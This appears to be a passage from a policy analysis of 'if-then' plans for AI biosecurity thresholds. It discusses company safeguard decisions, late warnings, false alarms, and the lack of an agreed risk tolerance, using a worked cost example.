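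Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted before knowing whether a model had passed a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters for dangerous biology questions and better protection against theft of the model. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

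In effect, the companies replaced "if the model is dangerous" with "if we can't show that it is safe enough". The new rule triggers earlier, as intended, but this makes the trigger a poor record of when a capability arrived. The Government Office for Science cites an Anthropic press release to support its claim that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025, but Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. Forecasters who use company announcements as data should record precautions separately from confirmed capabilities.

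By April 2026, both companies had placed their newest models at equivalent levels. According to NTI, they judged that GPT-5.5 and Mythos gave meaningful uplift to users with some technical background, but did not match expert help with new catastrophic weapons. SecureBio was unsure how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them.

These plans are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own thresholds. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. A bill introduced in the US Senate in February 2026 would make one safeguard mandatory by requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify customers. The requirement would apply regardless of what AI can do, so it is closer to building safeguards now than to an if-then plan. Analysts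 cited by NTI doubt that it would be enough, because screening for similarity to known sequences could miss designs that don't resemble them.

### Late warnings

An if-then plan fails if nobody notices that AI has crossed the threshold. This could easily happen, since a trial with volunteers can take eight months to produce results and some companies give outsiders no access to their best biodesign tools. In the example, suppose the tests miss an early arrival one time in three, and the agency then loses 104, slightly more than if it had waited. The expected loss of the if-then plan rises from 18.9 to about 20.8, so the plan is no longer better than waiting. Its worst-case loss is also more than twice the agency's limit.

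Planners can allow for a known delay in test results by setting the trigger lower. If scores rise by 12 points a year and results arrive eight months late, the trigger should be 8 points below the dangerous level. This does not help with sudden jumps or with tools that nobody outside the company can test. For those tools, regulators would need a rule requiring the company to report its results.

Some responses also cannot wait for a trigger. Open models need testing before release, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Guerra goes further and wants layered defences in place before AI's abilities in this area become undeniable. This is better advice for measures that take years to build. If-then plans suit responses that people can prepare cheaply and carry out quickly.

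### False alarms

Low thresholds will cause some false alarms. If there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and a test detects the capability 90% of the time but also flags 10% of harmless models, half of the test's alarms will be false.

The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 may have been an alarm of this kind. Active Site's trial, which included that model, found no clear benefit for novices. But the trial was small and tested only part of what Anthropic's threshold covers, so it does not show that the company was wrong. Precautions also have drawbacks. People interviewed for NTI's spring scan suggested that safeguards often get in the way of legitimate research.

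Whether to act on an alarm depends on the costs of acting on a false one and ignoring a real one. In the agency's table, building safeguards costs 20 more than waiting if the capability does not arrive until 2035, and saves 60 if it arrives in 2027. On those figures, acting makes sense if more than a quarter of alarms are real, so a test is good enough even if half its alarms are false. False alarms do less damage when the response is easy to reverse. For example, a company can loosen a filter when better evidence comes in, and give verified researchers access in the meantime. The calculation leaves out the risk that repeated false alarms will lead people to ignore the next one.

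### No agreed risk tolerance

The hardest problem is deciding where to set the threshold. Several of NTI's experts complained that the field had produced many evaluations without first agreeing how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic described the catastrophic biological risk from Mythos, with its safeguards, as "very low but not negligible". People who accept that description could still disagree about whether to release the model.

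Such a disagreement is about values, so more testing will not settle it. Governments set limits for other hazards, including nuclear power stations and dams, so they could in principle set one for AI. Those limits draw on engineering models and records of failures, but estimates of epidemic risk from AI come mainly from surveys whose respondents were wrong about when AI would match virologists on a test.

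An agency can still make some progress without an agreed limit on risk. People who would accept very different levels of risk may all support a cheap first step, such as independent tests before release, and disagree only about when to restrict a model. A plan can therefore set several thresholds, with cheap responses at the lower ones. The agency would still have to choose the level at which it blocks a release, and it should publish that level and its reasons before a model is waiting for approval.
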